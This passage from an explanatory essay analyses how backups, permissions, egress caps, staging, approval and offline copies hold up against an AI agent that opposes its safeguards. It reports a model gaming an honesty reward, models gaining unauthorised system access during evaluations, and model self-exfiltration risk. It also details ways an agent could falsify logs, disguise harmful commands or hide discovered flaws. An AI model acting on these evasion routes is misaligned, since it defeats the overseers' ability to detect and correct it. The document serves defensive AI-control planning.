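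Several safeguards described earlier failed one of these conditions. Railway's 48-hour window did not cover deletions made through its API. OpenZeppelin's time lock checked every command, but a command could set the delay to zero. The command filters in coding agents run to thousands of lines and still miss reworded versions of the commands they block.

A reference monitor enforces whatever authority people have granted, however unwise. Even a perfect one would not have prevented the deletion at PocketOS, because the agent's token permitted it. A recovery plan for an agent that opposes the safeguards must therefore also limit what the agent can destroy with the authority it legitimately holds.

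### Separation of duties

Separation of duties means that no single person, program or credential can complete a dangerous operation. To keep data recoverable, a company should have separate holders for the power to delete it, the power to remove its protection and the power to change the logs.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend separate roles for agents that coordinate work, agents that read data and agents that take action. They give the example of an agent that installs security patches and has broad write access to company devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both because its permissions allow it. A role limited to patching would have prevented the agent from changing the logs, however the request was worded.

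The holders also have to be independent. Suppose an approver wrongly accepts 5% of harmful requests. Two independent approvers would both accept only 0.25%. But if a fifth of each approver's mistakes have a cause that also misleads the other, the formula used earlier for backups gives about 1.2%, nearly five times as much. If both approvers run on the same model and that model opposes the safeguards, they may accept every harmful request. Companies should count agents that share a model as one party, even if each has its own credential.

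### Applying the test to each safeguard

The table assumes an agent that has ordinary working access, understands the safeguards and wants to defeat them.

| Safeguard | What the agent must be unable to do | Who could switch it off | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | Ignore them | The agent | Fails |
| Undo that the agent runs itself | Refuse or falsify the undo | The agent | Fails |
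| Soft deletion | Purge data or shorten the window | The storage administrator | Holds if someone else controls purging and people notice the loss in time |
| Delayed execution | Change the clock, the notice or the right to cancel | Whoever sets the delay | Holds if an independent reviewer reads every queued action |
| Staging | Commit changes or reach the real system another way | The machine's administrator | Holds if the boundary has no usable flaw and the reviewer recognises harm |
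| Immutable online backup | Close the account or delete the encryption key | The account owner or the provider | Holds for existing copies if the account and key are out of reach |
| Offline copy | Get somebody to connect it | Whoever keeps it | Holds for data already copied |
| Permission limits | Change its privileges or obtain another credential | The administrator of the access system | Holds if the service checks every request correctly |
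| Spending cap | Raise or reset the cap | Whoever renews it | Holds if every payment counts towards it |
| Human approval | Approve its own requests or choose which need approval | Whoever can allow automatic approval | Holds if reviewers see the real effects and have time to judge them |

The offline copy is the only safeguard that holds without relying on a running program to refuse the agent's requests. The others hold only under demanding conditions, several of which ordinary companies don't meet.

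The soft-deletion windows calculated earlier could be too short for an agent that opposes the safeguards, because people may take much longer to notice a loss that the agent has tried to hide. Automatic checks for missing data help more here than a longer window, provided they run under a credential the agent doesn't hold.

Delay has a worse weakness, because an action goes ahead even if nobody reviews it. If reviewers examine only half of the actions in time, instead of the 90% assumed earlier, and still accept 5% of the harmful ones they see, 52.5% of harmful actions go ahead under delay and only 2.5% under prior approval. Approval is safer against an agent that opposes the safeguards whenever reviewers might be absent or overloaded. If a company has to use delay, it should limit how many actions one agent can queue, so that reviewers can read them all.

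YoloFS comes close to meeting Anderson's first two conditions for file changes, because it works inside the Linux kernel. But that kernel has tens of millions of lines of code, far more than the systems Anderson thought too large to check. The user's review at the end is also harder with an opposed agent, which can try to make a harmful change look like part of the job, while a mistaken deletion looks harmless only by chance. Staging still prevents immediate destruction, but the user can be much less sure that an accepted change is sound.

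A compliance lock stops the agent from deleting existing backups, but if the agent prepares the data for the next backup, it can still fill that one with useless data. The backup program should read the production system directly, using its own credential, and someone other than the agent should test the resulting backup.

Permission checks are the safeguard most like a reference monitor, since a cloud service examines each request before acting on it. They work only if the agent has no credentials beyond those it was meant to have. An erring agent might come across a stray token, as the PocketOS agent did. A company should assume that an opposed agent will find and use any token within reach, and will therefore access everything it can.

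Spending caps are unusual among safeguards because the worst loss they allow is the same whether the agent has misunderstood the refund policy or wants to empty the account. The expected loss does change, because it depends on how often the agent goes wrong. Companies preparing for agents that oppose them should therefore rely on the worst-case figures.

Approval works as a safeguard only if the approver sees evidence that the agent did not write. An agent that opposes the safeguard can describe a harmful command as routine maintenance, so a separate program should report what the command does, as Caper does for changes it can try out first. For a payment or an email, which can't be tried out first, the program can at least show the exact amount, text and recipient.

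### Checkpoints and training data

At frontier laboratories, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, an agent that opposes the safeguards might damage a model in training, corrupt the training data for the next one, falsify a safety test or leak a model. The damaged model and the corrupted data are largely recoverable.

During training, a laboratory regularly saves the model's state in a checkpoint. In February 2026, Anthropic used one to undo three days of training on its model Mythos Preview. Staff had noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward for honesty. They returned to a checkpoint from before the model had learned to do this, changed the training exercises and resumed training.

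The rollback restored the model, but three days of time and computing power were lost. It worked because staff recognised the problem and still had a clean checkpoint. Changing the exercises mattered as much as the rollback, because the same training would probably have taught the model the same behaviour again.

The laboratory can restore training data in the same way if it keeps locked copies of each version. But replacing corrupted data does not repair a model that has already learned from it. The laboratory must also return to a checkpoint from before the corruption and retrain, so it needs a record of which data went into which checkpoint.

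In its April 2026 risk report, Anthropic considers whether a model that helps produce training data could use it to give a later model bad goals. The company filters much of its training data automatically and checks samples by hand, but it does not claim that this rules out the danger. It expects its checks to get stronger. Locked copies of the training data would let staff apply the stronger checks to old data and find corruption that nobody could recognise when the data was new.

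Staff also need to know that the model they are running is the one they restored. In October, Anthropic reported in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it had built a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights, the numbers learned in training that make up a model. The company now also signs all the text its models send internally, which has revealed one harmless fault.

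Each checkpoint contains a complete set of weights, so extra copies make total loss less likely but theft more likely. If each storage site has a 0.5% chance of a leak in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak rises from 0.5% with one site to about 2% with four. Encrypting the copies reduces this risk, but the laboratory must then protect the key from both theft and deletion. The usual advice to keep more copies is therefore weaker for model weights than for a customer database.

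### Logs and evaluation code

Logs and evaluation code are small and easy to back up. An agent that opposes the safeguards gains more by changing them than by deleting them, because a false log can hide an attack and a false test result can lead a company to release an unsafe model. A backup preserves the original, but nobody will check it unless something seems wrong.

Prevention is more important than restoration against a capable agent that opposes the safeguards. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to run agents in isolated areas "with no write access to logs". The agent's actions must still be logged, so a separate program should observe the agent and write the entries. The Directorate also recommends several independent monitoring systems that compare agents' reports with the system's own logs. A false report would then conflict with a record that the agent could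 not change.

Evaluation code needs similar protection. An agent may have to run a test, but it should not be able to change the test, the expected answers or the stored results. If agents help write evaluations, the agent being tested should not write or approve its own. Anthropic says that people review code before it enters the company's shared codebases, and that a Claude model also checks proposed changes. But the company merges research code less consistently than infrastructure code, so some experiments may not get the same review. Where two machines should not communicate, an automatic test can confirm after each change that they still cannot.

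These measures work only if the records cover the agent, as the deleted cluster jobs showed. By 1 January 2027 Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development, and to use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by human and AI insiders. Keeping these records in one place makes them easier to search but also makes the store an obvious target. The store should allow new entries but no changes to old ones, and the people and agents whose work it records should not administer it.

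### Model weights and caps on outgoing data

If an agent deletes a model's weights, the laboratory can restore them from a checkpoint, but it cannot recall leaked weights. Whoever has the file can copy it and run the model without the developer's safeguards.

Weights do have one helpful property, which is their size. Anthropic describes its own as multi-terabyte files and limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems, so that a large theft takes longer and is easier to detect. If the weights occupy *S* gigabytes, the cap is *C* gigabytes a day and staff stop the transfer after *t* days, the share that leaves is at most

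*Ct*/*S*.

The table applies this to a two-terabyte file.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to send the whole file | Share sent before staff stop it on day three |
|---|---|---|
| None, on a 10-gigabit connection | 27 minutes | 100% |
| 1,000 gigabytes a day | 2 days | 100% |
| 100 gigabytes a day | 20 days | 15% |
| 10 gigabytes a day | 200 days | 1.5% |

A tight cap on outgoing data is practical because ordinary answers are small. At four kilobytes each, a million answers take up only four gigabytes. But a company that sends a billion answers a day must allow four terabytes a day, enough for two copies of the file in the table. It therefore has to set a separate cap for each part of its system and allow almost no outgoing data from the machines that store the weights.

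The cap must also cover every connection to meet Anderson's first condition. Anthropic has set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, which is safer than listing forbidden destinations because a connection that everyone overlooked stays blocked. It has also reduced the number of people and automated accounts with permanent access to systems that hold weights.

Anthropic and OpenAI already use such limits. Anthropic listed caps on outgoing data and two-party approval among its protections in May 2025. ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use* quotes OpenAI as relying on "access controls, infrastructure hardening, egress controls, and monitoring", where egress means outgoing data. Neither company's statement gives the actual limits, so outsiders cannot calculate how long a theft would take.

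A cap on outgoing data does little to protect small secrets, because a password, a customer's medical record or a description of a new training method fits into a single message. The laboratory has to prevent the agent from reading these secrets in the first place.

Anthropic combines its cap with other controls. A second employee must approve access to the weights, cloud storage rules prevent staff from saving them outside approved locations, and privileged users must log in again every hour. The company's systems also reject sensitive operations from unapproved network locations, even when the credential is valid. This location check would limit a thief with a stolen password, but not an agent already running inside the approved network.

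The April report says these protections are meant to stop criminals, corporate spies and other attackers outside government, as well as unsophisticated insiders. Sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers are out of scope. Anthropic defines sophisticated insiders as those who have lasting access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. The company's roadmap counts AI systems among possible insiders, and the April report says Mythos Preview sometimes receives relatively sensitive internal access. An agent that opposed the safeguards and had access to systems that process weights would therefore resemble a sophisticated insider, which the protections are not designed to stop.

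The August report kept the same limits and added that no frontier developer can yet defend against the strongest state attackers, according to ai.rud.is. It lists ten controls but withholds caveats about six of them and doesn't identify which six. This secrecy may be sensible, but it means outsiders can't apply Anderson's test to the system.

### Flaws that models find in safeguards

Nearly all of these limits are software. A kernel separates the agent from the disk, an access service checks its credentials, and a network program enforces the cap. Any of these can contain a bug that lets through a request it should block. An agent that makes a mistake will rarely trigger such a bug by accident, but a capable agent that opposes the limits can search for one.

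Models have become very good at finding exploitable flaws in software. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) reports that Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws in almost every piece of software the company pointed it at. This software included several major cryptographic libraries, the shared code that other programs use to encrypt data and verify identities. The flaws in these libraries were mistakes in how programmers had implemented sound mathematics.

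Working with one researcher, Mythos Preview then found a weakness in the mathematics of HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. Such schemes prove that a message or a software update comes from the holder of a secret key. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard designed to withstand quantum computers, and had survived two years of expert review. The model found a better attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The attack effectively halved the key strength. For the smallest version, the expected work of recovering the key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

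Nobody was using HAWK to protect real systems, and its larger keys remain impractical to attack. The model also improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, with seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten, but the full cipher is unaffected. These results don't mean that an agent can break the encryption on today's backups, but they show that surviving years of human review is weaker evidence of security than it used to be.

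A simple model shows how quickly protection can decline. Suppose a layer of defence contains 20 programs, and a usable flaw in any one of them defeats the layer. If the flaws are independent, the earlier formula for the chance of at least one error gives these results.

| Chance of finding a usable flaw in each program | One layer fails | Two independent layers both fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.0% | 0.04% |
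| 1% | 18.2% | 3.3% |
| 5% | 64.2% | 41.2% |

The programs in the last row could be identical to those in the first, with only the agent's skill changed. A second layer helps a lot while flaws are hard to find, but much less once the agent can find them easily. Real layers often share code, which makes the second one even less useful.

In July, Anthropic disclosed incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. A misconfigured test environment run by another company had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of protection, the environment's configuration, when it needed several. It now asks its testing partners to check that the environment is isolated before every evaluation, keep access keys outside it and monitor the model in real time. It has also built a program that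 can block a suspicious action before it runs, end the task and alert a person.

Defenders can also use capable models to find and repair flaws that an agent could otherwise exploit. Anthropic has its models look for weaknesses in the isolated environments where it runs them, but acknowledges that the conclusion depends on the model not holding back during these tests. A model that opposes the safeguards could hide flaws it finds, which would make a clean result almost worthless, so people or an unrelated model should repeat the inspection.

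Anderson's third condition, that a safeguard be small enough to check thoroughly, matters more as models improve. A company can't do that for an entire operating system, but it may be able to for a small program that does nothing except refuse to delete a file before a certain date. Removing an unnecessary feature also removes any flaws in that feature, so the safest version of a backup system is likely to be the one with the fewest commands.

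### Copies that no command can reach

An offline copy depends much less on software because it is on a tape or drive that is not connected to anything. An agent that found every flaw in the company's network still could not send commands to the drive unless a person fetched it and plugged it in.

Suppose a company has three drives, writes a full copy to one of them each week and keeps the other two disconnected. If an agent destroys everything online, including the drive in use, the company could still recover from a disconnected drive, but slowly and with the loss of up to about a week of work. It could also keep a locked online backup for everyday mistakes and use the offline drives if the online system fails.

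An agent can still corrupt data before the company copies it to the offline backup drive, and it can attack the drive during the weekly connection. To recover, staff should connect the drive only to a clean computer that the agent cannot access. They also need instructions and encryption keys that are stored offline, because instructions on the damaged network will be of little use.

Disconnecting a backup copy is far easier than disconnecting a working laboratory. An "air-gapped" system has no network connection to the outside. In May 2026 Anthropic was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, a period in which it thinks powerful AI may arrive. By October it had built prototype isolated environments to measure how much they would slow its work. It had put less effort into the physical security they would also need, but planned to run some models in isolated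 environments soon.

Even a small company can realistically keep its backups offline, because staff need the backup drive only once a week, whereas they need a working network all day. Offline storage protects data from destruction, but it doesn't stop an agent from leaking the copy that remains online.

### Whether recovery is the right foundation

Building a control protocol on these practices makes the most sense for sabotage that takes many attempts. Anthropic argues that staff could reverse most of the harm from a model tampering with safety research if they caught it reasonably quickly. Catching even a small share of the attempts would probably be enough, because staff would then search for similar ones and undo those too. If staff have an independent 20% chance of catching each of ten attempts, they have an 89% chance of catching at least one. Weak monitoring can therefore be useful,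 but only if the company still has the logs, old code and clean data it needs to reverse the attempts it missed at first. Christiano's argument about low-stakes decisions also depends on being able to recover from early mistakes.

For leaks, by contrast, repeated attempts favor the attacker. If a barrier stops 99% of attempts to steal the weights, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% after ten independent attempts and 63% after a hundred. Detecting an attempt quickly can prevent later ones, but detecting a theft after it has succeeded doesn't undo it. Anthropic calls monitoring after the event "an unsuitable mitigation" for unrecoverable actions.

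In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August document, thezvi (2026) doubts that Anthropic can reliably stop future models from copying out their own weights. He also rejects the claim that the harm would probably be contained if a model did so. His broader objection is that Anthropic examines eight routes to disaster and treats success against them as evidence of general safety. The company designed its defences for those eight routes, so success against them is a poor guide to how it would cope with a route it hadn't examined.

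This is a serious objection to any list of threats, including the table of safeguards above. But it applies less to recovery than to prevention, because nobody has to predict how data will be lost in order to back it up. Railway, for example, did not have AI agents in mind when it made its off-site copies. An independent copy would be just as useful after an attack that nobody had imagined, as long as the attack destroyed data rather than disclosed it.

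Anderson warned that solving the procedural problems of a shared computer without solving the problem of malicious users gives an "illusion of security". A laboratory could make the same mistake by rehearsing restorations every week while an agent can reach the model weights. The rehearsals would be worthwhile, but their success would not be evidence that the weights were safe from a leak.

In its April report, Anthropic rated its weight security, other barriers and after-the-fact monitoring as only weak protection against a model copying itself to an outside server. It relied more on two judgments, that Mythos Preview was probably not inclined to do this and that an escaped copy could do only limited harm. Anthropic has since tightened its network security, so the rating may be out of date. But the first judgment is about the model's intentions, and a control protocol is supposed to work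 without relying on those. The second becomes less reassuring as models become more capable.
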